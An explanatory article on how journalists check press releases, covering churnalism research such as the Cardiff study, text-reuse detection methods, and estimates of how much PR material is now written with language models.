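# How newsrooms verify press releases and pitches written with AI

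## Press releases, the journalists who use them, and what checking means

A press release is a statement that an organisation writes for the media to use and usually lets them copy freely. Companies, ministries, universities and charities issue releases to announce products, contracts or research, and sometimes to answer criticism. A pitch is a shorter message asking a journalist to cover a story or quote a person. Public relations (PR) staff write both, either inside the organisation or at an agency it hires. By the usual account, the practice dates from the 1880s, when the US congressman Benjamin Butler began sending journalists opinions prepared in advance.

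A press release is written like a news story. It opens with a headline and a paragraph that sums up the announcement, refers to its issuer in the third person, and puts opinions in quotation marks, so that a reporter can copy it with little rewriting. In March 2002, for example, the New York property firm W. P. Carey announced that it had bought eight warehouses from the French retailer Carrefour for about $91 million and leased them back to Carrefour for nine years. The release lists the towns, floor area and ceiling heights, then quotes a W. P. Carey director and an executive at the bank that financed the purchase.

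### From draft to story

In *Constructing Press Releases*, Sleurs, Jacobs and Van Waes reprint the Carrefour release as an example and then show how such a text is written. In the autumn of 2001 they followed a 26-year-old writer, whom they call Mark, at an Antwerp PR agency for technology companies. One client, a software company, had just won a contract to automate a large Belgian bank's marketing. Mark had a company brochure, the text of a speech by the bank's spokesperson and a magazine interview. The spokesperson had said in the speech that users needed no special training. Mark thought this wording rather negative and wrote about the program's user-friendly interface instead.

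He handled quotations in much the same way. Ideally, he explained, you phone the chief executive and talk, but he usually wrote what he thought the executive would say and sent it for approval, which he mostly got without trouble. A quotation written this way is a position the executive has authorised, and often not something the executive actually said.

The approval process also served as the fact check. Mark emailed the draft to the client's business manager and advised checking all the numbers, including a claim that preparing and running a campaign now took one month instead of three. So the company that stood to gain from the numbers was the one checking them. Mark moved a delicate sentence about the bank's earlier reliance on its own software into a quotation from the client's manager, because a quoted person can always ask to have the words removed. The sentence was gone by the second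 version. After the third, the bank withdrew for strategic reasons, and the agency never sent the release. This is one writer at one agency a quarter of a century ago, but it shows that the purpose of approval is to produce a text that nobody involved objects to. The client wants to look like a market leader, the client's customer wants a say in what becomes public, and the agency wants to keep the client.

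Once a release is approved, the sender can email it to journalists directly or pay a newswire such as PR Newswire to distribute it. Unlike a news agency such as Reuters, a newswire of this kind distributes companies' own statements. The PR blog Sword and the Script reports a 2026 survey by the software firm BuzzStream in which 65% of some 150 digital PR people, most of them British, used no distribution service. The sample is small and covers only one part of the trade. PR Newswire, which makes its money from distributing releases, expects demand to hold up. Its *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) reports that 93% of US communicators expected to send at least as many releases in the coming year. That announcement is itself a release, and the Australian news agency AAP carries it on its website, with a notice underneath that AAP had no part in creating it. A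 reporter who finds the same claim on three news sites may therefore have found three copies of one release.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Pitching journalists with Muck Rack’s The State of Journalism 2026* (2026), 86% of journalists surveyed by the PR software company Muck Rack said that at least some of their work had begun with a pitch, and 43% said they rarely received pitches relevant to their beats. In Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026), 66% of nearly 2,000 journalists relied on PR material for story ideas. Muck Rack and Cision both sell to PR departments and profit from the impression that journalists depend on PR, so their figures should be discounted somewhat. Many story ideas also never become stories. In the four weeks of 1987 covered by *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News*,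 producers and assignment editors at an Indianapolis television station kept less than a quarter of the incoming material at the first cut.

Reporters decide how to use the releases they don't discard. They want an accurate story that suits their beat, and they have a deadline to meet. In *Writing from news sources*, Van Hout, Pander Maat and De Preter (2011) logged the keystrokes of De Preter, a senior business reporter, as he turned a release on the Belgian launch of Apple TV into an article. The ready-made text let him write fast, but it also led him to add his own angles to balance the story and raise its news value. At the other extreme, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) found in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* that a 2006 *Daily Mail* article about a hay fever vaccine reproduced a release from the drug company Cytos and added no original material.

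### Why newsrooms take the material

A reporter who starts from nothing has to find the event, learn the facts, reach the people involved and get usable quotes from them. A press release supplies all of this for free. In *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), the American communication scholar Oscar Gandy called such ready-made material an information subsidy, because it lowers a newsroom's cost of producing a story and so raises the supplier's chance of coverage. Gandy, as quoted by Lewis and colleagues, described efforts "to increase the consumption of persuasive messages by reducing their costs". The supplier pays the press officer's wages but gives the newsroom no money. The newsroom saves a reporter's hours, and the supplier's message appears under a journalist's name.

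In an interview recorded in 2019 and published as *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (Pooley, 2024), Gandy argued that powerful actors use information subsidies to extend their existing influence, which deepens inequality. A tenants' group can email a newsroom as easily as a property developer can, but it has no press officer to prepare the material.

PR people may, however, bring in stories that deserve coverage and widen the range of sources an editor can choose from. Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) accept this in *Four Rumours and an Explanation*, but they found that business accounted for 38% of the PR material in the British press coverage they examined, while ordinary citizens informed 2% of stories. By contrast, the Indianapolis producers kept material from non-profit and interest groups most often and from government and business least often. Editors can evidently select against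 the richest suppliers, but they may not do so when short of time.

A press release is both useful and one-sided because its issuer knows more than anyone else about its own affairs. W. P. Carey knew the price and lease terms before any reporter did, and had little to gain from misstating facts that Carrefour could contradict. But it also chose which facts to include, and it left out the rent, which largely determines whether Carrefour got a good deal.

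Relying too much on such material is called churnalism, meaning news copy made wholly or mainly from press releases or agency text, with little reporting added. Johnston and Forde (2017), in *Churnalism*, trace the word's first appearance in print to *Journalism*, a 2004 textbook by Tony Harcup, who credited Waseem Zakir, a business journalist at BBC Scotland. Harcup (2008) tells the story in *Reporters need to ask what they're not being told*. In the pub after a National Union of Journalists meeting, people were complaining that reporters hardly ever left the office, and a union organiser mentioned a man who had a name for it. Harcup rang Zakir, who explained that reporters used to go out and find their own stories, but now agency copy arrived and they would "churn it out", perhaps with a local quotation added. A web search for the word at the time found nothing. It caught on in early 2008,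 when the *Guardian* writer Nick Davies used it in and around his book *Flat Earth News*, which drew on a Cardiff University count of PR and agency material in British news.

Ponsford (2008) questioned the charge of churnalism in *Journalism or ‘churnalism’*, a column in the trade paper *Press Gazette*. Ponsford suggested that good reporters learn to write simple stories quickly to free time for investigation, and asked whether journalism had always involved some churning. That defence holds if the time saved goes into reporting and if the simple stories were safe to write quickly, which depends on checking.

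### Three questions for a checker

Checking a press release means asking whether the source is real, whether the claim is true, and what the sender has left out. The Carrefour release shows that each question takes different work to answer.

To check the source, a reporter would want to confirm that W. P. Carey issued the text, that Chantal Gautier was General Director of the lending bank, and that she had approved the words attributed to her. It doesn't matter much if a press officer wrote them, as long as someone at the bank saw them, but it matters a great deal if nobody there did. The reporter has to find the phone number outside the release, since a forger would include a fake one.

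A reporter can check some of the claims against each other. The firm gave the price as both $91 million and €104 million, which implies a rate of 87.5 US cents to the euro, and the reporter can look up whether that matches the day's rate. The price works out to about $26 a square foot for 3.46 million square feet, which a property correspondent could compare with other warehouse sales. Consistent figures can still be false, so proof has to come from Carrefour or a property register. The W. P. Carey director gave no figures to support the remark that tight credit was making such deals the preferred choice of growing companies, so without other evidence a reporter can only print it as opinion.

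Omission is the hardest of the three to check because there is no sentence to examine. Harcup wanted trainee journalists to learn to ask what they are not being told. Here that would include the rent and whether anyone else had bid. Quotations can also hide things. Mark told Sleurs and colleagues that big American companies, which have the money for it, like to add a favourable remark from an industry analyst, preferably a big name. The analyst is real and may well have approved every word, but the reader doesn't know about the payment.

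Verification, in the strict sense, means establishing independently of the sender that a source is who it claims to be and that its claims are true. Confirming one does not confirm the other, because an impostor can send accurate facts and a genuine company can send false ones. Verification in this sense does not cover what a press release leaves out. Finding that takes knowledge of the subject, or a call to somebody with a different interest in it.

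### What a language model changes

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and edit prose. PR people adopted these tools quickly. Axios' *PR professionals have tripled AI use since 2023* (2025) describes a Muck Rack survey of 1,013 of them in late 2024, in which three in four used generative AI at work, nearly three times the share in March 2023. Nine in ten said it made them faster, and 72% used it for first drafts. A year later the share using it was still around 75%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Attitudes towards AI in public relations and the general public* (2026), while Cision's *Inside PR 2026* puts it at 91%. The gap is a reason not to rely on any one vendor's figure, and all of these numbers describe people's habits rather than the share of text that a model wrote.

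An LLM can draft a press release from a page of notes or lengthen a thin one. It can rewrite an announcement for a trade magazine or a local paper, and open each pitch with a line about the recipient's latest article. Companies also use AI to translate their material and adapt it to other formats. Rohrbach and Makhortykh interviewed communication managers at ten large Swiss companies for *A Matter of Mindset?* (2024), and many of the companies had long used AI for translation. One manager looked forward to giving AI a release and getting back a tweet and a LinkedIn post.

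An LLM will also invent quotations. Sleurs and colleagues recorded Mark thinking aloud as he wrote another release, which took him 92 minutes. Halfway through, he had almost finished everything except two quotations, and he spent the second half on those and on revisions. He returned to the chief executive's quotation for a third time 27 minutes after first trying to write it. An LLM produces a passable quotation in seconds, but Mark had the client's annual reports and earlier releases in front of him. A model with thin notes may add a customer or a percentage that nobody supplied, and the invented figure will look real. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that an LLM presents as fact.

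AI reduces the work of writing, translating and tailoring press releases and pitches, but knowing the facts and getting a client to approve them take as much work as before. Outreach has changed less, at least by PR people's own account. Michael Smart PR's *The AI gap hiding in PR workflows* gives Muck Rack's 2026 figures as 74% using AI for writing but 30% for building media lists and contacting journalists. An agency that waits for approval can send only as much as its clients have time to read. Senders who skip approval, perhaps because the expert or the company does not exist, don't have this limit, so they gain the most from faster writing.

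Some PR departments are adding checks of their own. More than half of respondents to the late-2024 survey worked without an AI policy, and a year later 51% had one, though having a policy doesn't necessarily mean that someone checks each figure against its source. The Swiss managers insisted on manual checks, and respondents to Muck Rack (2026) listed unchecked AI output among their worries.

Suppose a model cuts the time Mark takes to draft a release from 92 minutes to 15. In a working day of seven and a half hours, he could write thirty drafts instead of not quite five. Ringing the bank to confirm Gautier's words would still take as long as it did in 2002 and depend on somebody picking up. AI tools can shorten parts of the checking, such as listing the claims in a release or finding a company's accounts, but confirmation has to come from a person or a record outside the sender's control.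 Writing a release has therefore become much faster, while checking one may not have. In 2008, when a release could still take a writer like Mark an hour and a half, Lewis and colleagues were already examining the complaint that journalists had no time to check stories.

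## Measuring how much news is built on press releases

A newsroom can measure how heavily it relies on press releases by checking a sample of its published stories. For each story, someone looks for the release behind it and records how much of the story came from that release and whether the reporter checked the main claim. Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University did this for British national news in 2006, and people still cite their figures in arguments about churnalism. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* describes their method in enough detail for a newsroom to copy it.

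### Sampling, matching and coding stories

The Cardiff team collected every domestic news story from one week in late March and one in late April, which made it less likely that a single big event would skew the results. The sample contained 2,207 stories from the *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Times*, *Daily Telegraph* and *Daily Mail*, and 402 items from television bulletins and Radio 4 news programmes.

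A newsroom can sample fewer stories, but its estimate will be less precise. Suppose an editor samples 200 and traces 38 of them, or 19%, mainly to releases. Chance could shift that figure about five points either way, so the true share is probably between 14% and 24%. If a repeat a year later gives 25%, the editor can't conclude that dependence has grown, because two samples of this size can easily differ by eight points by chance. The editor also has to decide beforehand whether to count one-paragraph briefs. They made up a quarter of the Cardiff press sample, and short items were especially likely to come from PR.

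Finding the release behind a story is the slow part. The best search term is a quotation or an unusual figure, because a reporter who rewrites everything else will usually leave those alone. Editors can search the previous day's agency copy, the issuer's website and the newswires. Unlike the Cardiff team, who had to work from outside the newsroom, they can also search its inbox and ask the reporter. The dates also need checking, because a release that resembles a story may be a reply to it. *Who takes the lead?* (2021), a University of Amsterdam study, compared 17,221 releases with 74,067 articles day by day and found influence running in both directions.

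Lewis and colleagues then sorted stories by whether all, most, some or little of the content came from PR material, with a separate category for stories that looked like PR but had no release they could find. They also recorded whether the reporter had tested or added to the story's main source. A *Guardian* report on job cuts in the health service counted as a thorough check because the reporters had interviewed a large number of hospital trusts. A *Guardian* story about a breast cancer drug counted as a brief one because it drew on a release from the drug's maker, Novartis, and added a short quotation from an outside cancer expert. A *Daily Mail* story about heavy drinking counted as no check because it relied on a medical society's release and quoted nobody else.

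These codes record only what appears in the published story. A reporter who called a hospital and confirmed a number, but didn't mention the call in the story, would score the same as one who never called. The scale also combines context and verification, although an outside expert may comment on a company's claim without knowing whether it is true. An editor can fix both problems by asking the reporter what they did and recording the answer separately.

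A second person should code some of the stories without seeing the first person's answers. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs of news articles. They agreed every time on whether a pair involved real copying, but they chose the same label, such as agency copy or press release, for only 84 pairs. An editor can therefore trust the plain count of stories that came from releases more than the finer grades.

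### What the Cardiff team found

The table gives Lewis and colleagues' results as percentages of stories, first for PR material alone and then for PR material combined with agency copy and other media.

| How much of the story came from the material | PR: press | PR: broadcast | PR, agencies, other media: press | PR, agencies, other media: broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 38 | 21 |
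| Most | 9 | 7 | 22 | 13 |
| Part of a mix | 11 | 14 | 13 | 25 |
| Little | 11 | 21 | 7 | 20 |
| None found | 46 | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| Suspected or unclear | 13 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

19% of press stories and 17% of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from PR material. Health stories relied on it most, at 37%. Including material from news agencies and other media raises the totals to 60% of press stories and 34% of broadcast items.

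The 60% includes stories based on agencies' own reporting, so it is not a measure of PR. The *Guardian*'s account of a murder trial, for example, took all its facts and quotations from agency copy. But agencies also pass on press releases. Of the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from PR material, 47% closely followed agency copy.

Lewis and colleagues traced one such story back to the insurer Friends Provident, which had commissioned research claiming that family homes were turning into "ant hills" as people in their thirties moved back in with their parents. The company used the findings to promote a new kind of shared pension. The Press Association (PA), the main British news agency, ran a story in which every quotation and all but one fact came from the company's two press releases. The *Daily Telegraph* then published an article that took three quarters of its text from the releases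 and added an interview with a 28-year-old who lived with her parents.

In another case, PA condensed a parliamentary committee's release on tax credits and attached a £15.8 billion figure to the wrong year. The *Express* printed the same mistake the next day. Agency copy can therefore introduce errors as well as repeat what a release says.

The figures on checking matter more to an editor than the 60%, but they have had less attention. Some 87% of stories rested on one main source. Among these, half of the press stories visibly tried to check that source or put it in context, and only 19% did so thoroughly. For broadcast stories, the figures were 72% and 42%. The team also picked out 112 press articles that depended on a specific factual claim, and 70% of them offered no corroboration. That group is small, about one press story in twenty, so the exact percentage matters less than the general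 lack of checking, which also appears in the larger sample.

### Why the PR figure is a minimum, and where "80%" comes from

Lewis and colleagues counted a story as PR only when they could find the material behind it, but much PR leaves no such material. Mark Borkowski, publicist to the television presenter Noel Edmonds, told them that his firm had promoted Edmonds's comeback by placing interviews with a few chosen outlets and giving remarks to journalists it knew, without sending out promotional material. A researcher who found no release might record the coverage as independent. In other cases the team strongly suspected a release. When the *Independent* reported that *Rainbow* had topped a poll commissioned by a BBC magazine on favourite children's programmes, the researchers could not find the announcement and put the story in the "suspected" row.

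Every release that coders fail to trace lowers the count, so 19% is best treated as a minimum. Coders can also overcount, since a reporter and a press officer may have drawn on the same public report. But a coder who finds a release's quotations in a story is unlikely to be wrong very often.

Neither of the two possible origins in the Cardiff report supports the claim, common in discussions of churnalism, that 80% of news comes from PR. One is an estimate by Julia Hobsbawm, a PR specialist, who told the researchers that at least 60% and more commonly 80% of an outlet's content had "a PR element in it". Her estimate covered any PR influence, however small. The other is the table above, where the first four rows for press stories in the combined column add up to 80. That total includes agency copy and other newspapers' reporting, and counts stories that used very little of either.

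Nick Davies's figure has a similar problem. The trade website Journalism.co.uk, in *New site aims to expose practice of 'churnalism'*, credits Davies with the claim that PR material appears in 54% of news stories. In the Cardiff table, 41% of press stories have traceable PR content, and the total reaches 54% only if the 13% of suspected cases are included.

### Counting shared words

The Cardiff team spent a great deal of time checking thousands of stories by hand. Later researchers used software to match text, and some of it was open to the public. The Sunlight Foundation's *Churnalism US* (2013) describes a website and browser extension that compared a news article with a database of press releases and Wikipedia pages and alerted the reader to matching text. The tool used a search engine that the Media Standards Trust, a British charity, had developed for a similar site.

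Programs of this kind usually split each text into overlapping runs of words and count the runs two texts share. Split into three-word runs, called trigrams, "hire 200 workers today" gives "hire 200 workers" and "200 workers today". A common score, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared runs by the number of distinct runs across both texts. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts that share no runs.

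Suppose a company called Acme issues a release that says, "The company will open a new factory in Leeds next spring and hire 200 workers." One reporter changes two details, and another rewrites the sentence.

| Text | Trigrams | Shared with the release | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: "The company will open a new factory in Leeds next spring and hire 200 workers." | 13 | – | – |
| Light edit: "Acme will open a new factory in Leeds next spring and hire 200 staff." | 12 | 10 | 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 |
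| Rewrite: "Leeds is to gain 200 jobs when Acme opens a plant there next spring." | 12 | 0 | 0 ÷ 25 = 0 |

The rewritten sentence keeps the same place, date and number of jobs, with no sign that anyone checked them. It gets the same score as a story about football.

Length also lowers the score. If a 400-word story copies one 60-word passage from a 300-word release, the two share 58 of 638 trigrams and score 0.09, although the passage may be the whole reason for the story. An editor will learn more from the share of the story's trigrams that also appear in the release, which here is 58 of 398, or 15%.

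Researchers therefore have to choose a cut-off and test it by hand. Vogler and Schäfer (2020), in *Growing Influence of University PR on Science News Coverage?*, compared 13,985 newspaper articles that mentioned the University of Zurich with the university's releases and web news from 2003 to 2017. They set the cut-off at a Jaccard score of only 0.009 and treated the 2,296 articles (16%) that met it as coming from releases. To test this, they read samples of 100 pairs. In these samples, every match above 0.030 was right, as were 81% of those between 0.009 and 0.030. Below the cut-off, 5% were matches that the software had missed. Because that group contained more than 11,000 articles, the software probably missed over 500 release-based stories, more than the 340 or so articles it wrongly matched.

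Even the hand check could not detect a full rewrite, because Vogler and Schäfer accepted a match only if the two texts shared at least one trigram. Their conclusion that university PR gained influence over the fifteen years is also uncertain, because the correlation between year and influence was 0.24 with a p-value of 0.39, which chance could easily produce. The evidence for a difference in tone is stronger. Articles based on releases had about three times the odds of being positive about the university compared with other articles.

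Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, looked for shared runs of five and seven words in a database of some 162,000 articles that leading British and American news sites published in a month of 2017 and about 24,600 PR Newswire releases. Nicholls found little large-scale recycling of releases, but warned that the method might be the reason. If PR Newswire did not carry a release, the software would treat the first article to copy it as the original. PR people had also been moving from general releases to emails to individual journalists, which outsiders cannot collect.

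Paraphrase has become a more serious problem now that software can do it. Metales and colleagues asked three LLMs to paraphrase 200 news articles while keeping every fact, name and number. Their overlap detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals, although it caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers usually edit agency copy. Reporters who put releases through an AI rewriting tool would produce this kind of copy, and an overlap count would make the newsroom appear to be growing more independent.

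Comparing meaning instead of words can find paraphrased material, but it tends to match too much. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) used software that represents each sentence's meaning as a set of numbers to look for foreign agency material in 1,037 English-language articles from the Slovenian Press Agency. It found some in 52% of the articles, nearly all of it paraphrased or merged from several places. In a test on a set of known paraphrases, however, the software gave high scores both to real paraphrases and to similar sentences with different meanings. Two reporters who cover the same factory opening independently will also write sentences with much the same meaning.

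Metales and colleagues counted how many of the names in a later article were missing from the earlier one, reasoning that a reporter who did some work would bring in new people and places. This method separated LLM rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, though no better than the best meaning-based model they tested. On ordinary news stories that shared a source, it recognised only 17%. A newsroom auditing its own stories can use software to produce a shortlist, but a person still has to decide whether each story came from the release.

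### The Dutch result

Boumans (2018), in *Subsidizing the news?*, reached a much less alarming conclusion than the Cardiff team. The study used automated analysis to look for the influence of 4,455 press releases from companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on Dutch newspapers and news agency copy over ten years. It measured whether a release had prompted an article and how much of the release's wording the article reproduced. About one in ten newspaper articles began with a release, and the share was slightly higher at the news agency. Boumans found no routine copying and pasting at either, and no increase over the decade.

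The Dutch figure of 10% and the Cardiff figure of 19% are not directly comparable. Nicholls points out that the Dutch figure is a share of the articles that mentioned the sampled organisations, whereas Lewis and colleagues counted all domestic news. Suppose a paper prints 1,000 stories, 100 of them mention one of those organisations, and ten of those 100 are based on its releases. The Dutch method gives 10%, but those ten stories are 1% of the paper. The other 900 may include many that came from the police or a ministry, which the Dutch method would not count.

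The Dutch test was also looser in one respect, because it could count an article that started with a release but contained mostly original reporting. The nearest Cardiff counterpart is probably the 41% of press stories with any traceable PR content. Government and public bodies, which Boumans's sample left out, supplied 44% of the PR material in the British press. Businesses and NGOs supplied 49%. By rough arithmetic, counting only their material would lower the 41% to about 20%, which suggests that the choice of senders could account for a good part of the gap.

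Some of the remaining difference may come from how the studies matched articles to releases. The Cardiff researchers followed up leads one by one and could recognise a reworded release, while automated comparison works worst on the most heavily rewritten articles. A release that reaches a paper through an agency gets rewritten twice, which makes it harder to match automatically.

The countries may also differ. The average British national paper in the Cardiff report had 14.6 pages of editorial content in 1985 and 41 in 2006, while the number of editorial staff changed little, so each journalist had far more space to fill. It is harder to say whether Dutch papers were under the same pressure. Boumans's doctoral thesis, *Outsourcing the news?* (2016), found that Dutch print newspapers were not churnalism factories, but that the news agency largely steered both the topics and the wording of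 online news. Boumans and colleagues (2018) traced agency copy in a larger set of Dutch articles, and according to Nicholls, 48% of them came mostly from the national agency, ANP.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate for another newsroom, because the Cardiff figure covers five papers in two weeks twenty years ago and the Dutch one covers only coverage of selected organisations. Still, the Dutch result is good evidence that heavy copying isn't inevitable, and the Cardiff result shows that it can happen at well-regarded papers.

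Some research instead measures how many releases get any coverage. *No, issuing a press release is not a good way*, published in The Loop, describes how political scientists searched five newspapers for traces of a year's releases from prominent interest groups, using keywords, topics and shared words. As the title suggests, they found little. But a newsroom can ignore most releases and still depend heavily on them. If it receives a thousand releases and uses twenty, it has ignored 98% of them, but if it published only forty stories that day, half of them came from releases.

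### Finding stories that challenge a release

A story can take most of its facts from a press release and still be good journalism if the reporter tested them. In *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?*, Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such testing automatically. They collected about 250,000 press releases and 650,000 news articles that linked to them. They found some pairs by searching nine financial newspapers for links to releases, and others by looking for pages that linked to the press offices of large American companies. The researchers dropped pairs in which the link came in the bottom half of the article or the two texts appeared more than a month apart.

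The method uses a language model to compare one sentence from the release with one from the article and estimate whether the article's sentence supports the release's, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. In one example, Tesla said it had dismissed workers after ordinary performance reviews and not because of a union campaign, while an article reported employees' complaints that the company tracked their activity down to the keystroke. For each sentence in the release, the software averages the strongest scores it finds in the article, then averages the highest of those results to score the whole document. An article counts as covering a release if it supports or contradicts enough of the release's sentences, and as challenging it if it contradicts enough of them.

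Spangher and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs by hand to train and test the system. The best version had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 for coverage and 73.0 for challenge. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items the system finds. The system is accurate enough to compare thousands of articles but not to judge one reporter's story.

Articles that contradicted releases more also quoted more sources, with a median of nine in the top quarter for contradiction and three in the bottom quarter. Length may explain part of this, since longer articles have room for more sources and more disagreement. Still, counting the sources that have no tie to the issuer takes little extra work in a newsroom audit.

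The collection cannot show how much news depends on releases because it contains only articles that link to one. It will usually miss articles in which a reporter pastes in a release without credit, the case that worries editors most.

The team then tested whether LLMs could plan this kind of story. They gave a model 300 releases that had drawn critical coverage and asked it to spot the spin in each one and suggest angles and kinds of source. Another model compared the suggestions with what the reporter had done. The best system, a version of GPT-3.5 trained further on examples of reporters' plans, had an F1 score of 63.6 for angles and 27.9 for sources. Two journalists rated the models' ideas as less creative than the reporters'.

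These models date from early 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what an LLM can do for a reporter now. The comparison was also strict. The models saw only the release, while the reporters knew the company's history, and some models took Theranos releases at face value despite the blood-testing firm's troubles. A sensible angle that the reporter did not pursue counted as a mistake. The gap between angles and sources is still useful. A model can often find the weak point in a release from its wording, but it needs information from outside the text to work out who else would know.

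### Newer measurements

Researchers have kept measuring, but few have repeated the Cardiff exercise. *Limited corporate influence on social media news* (Yan and Kroon, 2025) analysed 199,273 tweets that 295 American companies and 16 news outlets posted in 2021. When companies paid more attention to a topic, the outlets paid slightly less attention to it the next day, and the topic's newsworthiness drove coverage. This counts against the idea that companies can easily set the news agenda, but the study covers tweets, and a company that fails to interest the press in a topic may still get its release copied. *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025) examines Latvian agency copy about a local government reform.

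Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected a newer set of 72,000 releases that at least one of 17 outlets had picked up and 195,000 that none had. They built it to study how well software can predict editors' choices, so it doesn't record whether journalists copied or checked the releases. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles were near-copies of something at another outlet, but only eight of the 150 matched pairs they labelled were press releases. Most of the others were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The articles date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

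None of these studies tests whether AI drafting has changed how much press material ends up in the news. To test that, researchers would need comparable samples of stories from before and after PR staff started using LLMs, coded the same way, and would need to know which releases an LLM had written.

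## Estimating how much press material is written with AI

Nobody outside a PR department can see which tool wrote a release, so researchers either infer it from the text or ask the people who send it. Estimates of 24%, 48% and 70% for corporate press releases could all be right because they measure different things. The 24% is a share of the text in late 2023, the 48% is a share of releases in June 2026, and the 70% is a share of PR people surveyed that autumn.

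### Estimating a share from word frequencies

LLMs use some words more often than people do. One such word in one sentence is weak evidence of AI writing, but the difference becomes detectable over thousands of sentences. In a study of 490,000 web pages, Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found that software misjudges some individual documents, but that certain words, phrases and punctuation marks are clearly more common in large collections of AI text.

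Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used this difference to study 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. They wanted to know how much of the text an LLM had written or substantially changed. The method, which they had first developed for peer reviews at AI conferences, works like this:

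1. Collect releases from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and treat them as human writing.
2. Have an LLM write a comparable set. Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their main results.
3. Count how often each word appears in the sentences of each set. From these counts, work out P(x), the probability of a sentence x in human writing, and Q(x), its probability in LLM writing.
4. Find the mixture of the two that best fits the sentences in the releases under study.

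The mixture has one unknown, the share of LLM sentences, written α. If an LLM wrote a share α of the sentences, the probability of meeting sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the value of α that makes all n sentences together most probable, which is the value that gives the highest total for

L(α) = log[(1 − α)P(x₁) + αQ(x₁)] + … + log[(1 − α)P(xₙ) + αQ(xₙ)]

Suppose the method used only one word, "showcasing", which appears in 1% of human sentences and 6% of LLM sentences. If it appears in 2% of sentences in the new releases, the estimated share of LLM text is 20%, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 6% is 2%. With thousands of words, no single share fits every word exactly, so the formula finds the share that fits best overall. The result is an estimate for the whole collection and doesn't identify which sentences the LLM wrote.

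In the same example, the estimate will be wrong if people or models change how often they use "showcasing". If people start to use it in 1.5% of their sentences, the method will estimate a 10% LLM share in releases written without an LLM. If a newer model uses it in only 3% of its sentences, the method will estimate an 8% share when the true share is 20%.

The method put the LLM share at 2% to 3% for releases from before ChatGPT, when the true figure must have been close to zero, so this is its false-positive baseline. The estimates began to climb a few months after ChatGPT appeared, reaching 24.3% on Newswire and 16.4% on PR Newswire by December 2023. They then levelled off, at 23.8% and 16.5% in September 2024. Science and technology releases had the highest share on PR Newswire, at 16.8% in late 2023. The estimate for United Nations country teams was not far below those for companies,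 at 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024, and was about 20% for teams in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with known shares of LLM text. The estimates were two to three percentage points too high in almost every test. A PR Newswire mixture with 12.5% LLM text scored 15.6%, and a Newswire mixture with 22.5% scored 25.0%. Correcting for this error puts the real shares in December 2023 nearer 13% on PR Newswire and 22% on Newswire. The researchers nevertheless call their results a lower bound, because the method can't reliably detect LLM text that a person has heavily edited, or text from a model that imitates people well. Missing such text would make the estimates too low, and the tests didn't measure by how much.

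The flat line through 2024 is ambiguous for the same reason. Liang and colleagues mention that everyone who wanted to use an LLM may already have been doing so, or that newer models may have written less like GPT-3.5, so their text was not counted. When they repeated the analysis with text from an August 2024 version of GPT-4, the estimates rose only slightly, so an outdated comparison model probably doesn't explain much of the flattening.

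News coverage of the study often misreported what it had measured, presenting a share of text as a share of releases. Scimex's article was titled *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, and Gizmodo reported that about one release in four was AI-generated. If an LLM wrote 24% of the sentences in 100 releases of 20 sentences each, it wrote 480 sentences. Those could make up 24 entire releases, or five sentences in each of 96. A word count cannot distinguish these cases, though they are very different for someone opening the releases.

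### Labelling each release with a detector

An AI text detector judges one document at a time, so it can be used to count AI-written releases. The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since LLM writing tends to consist of likely words. Commercial detectors are neural networks trained on examples. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the company behind GPTZero trains it on large collections of human text and of LLM text from several models. Pangram's developers pair each human sample with a closely matching LLM text, so that the network has to learn differences in style rather than subject matter. They also retrain it on human texts that it wrongly flagged.

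Pangram estimates the probability that each segment of a document is AI text, then combines the results to label the document human, mixed or AI. In November 2026 the company published its own count of press releases, *Half of Press Releases Now Use AI* (Aerts, 2026). Pangram scanned 178,672 English-language releases from twelve months of PR Newswire and reported AI text in 34% of them. The share rose from 22% in August 2025 to a peak of 48% in June 2026.

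Some of that rise may be seasonal. Finance, energy and biotechnology had the lowest AI shares, and many companies publish quarterly results in early August but few do in June. Still, a change in the mix of senders is unlikely to explain a doubling.

Only a quarter of the flagged releases were fully AI (15,205, or 8.5% of everything Pangram scanned). The rest mixed human and AI text, and the median flagged release was 52% AI. The Media Copilot republished Pangram's article under a headline calling nearly half of press releases "AI-written", which is true only if a release with one AI paragraph counts as AI-written. Pangram's article is also an information subsidy, because it provides ready-made charts and findings.

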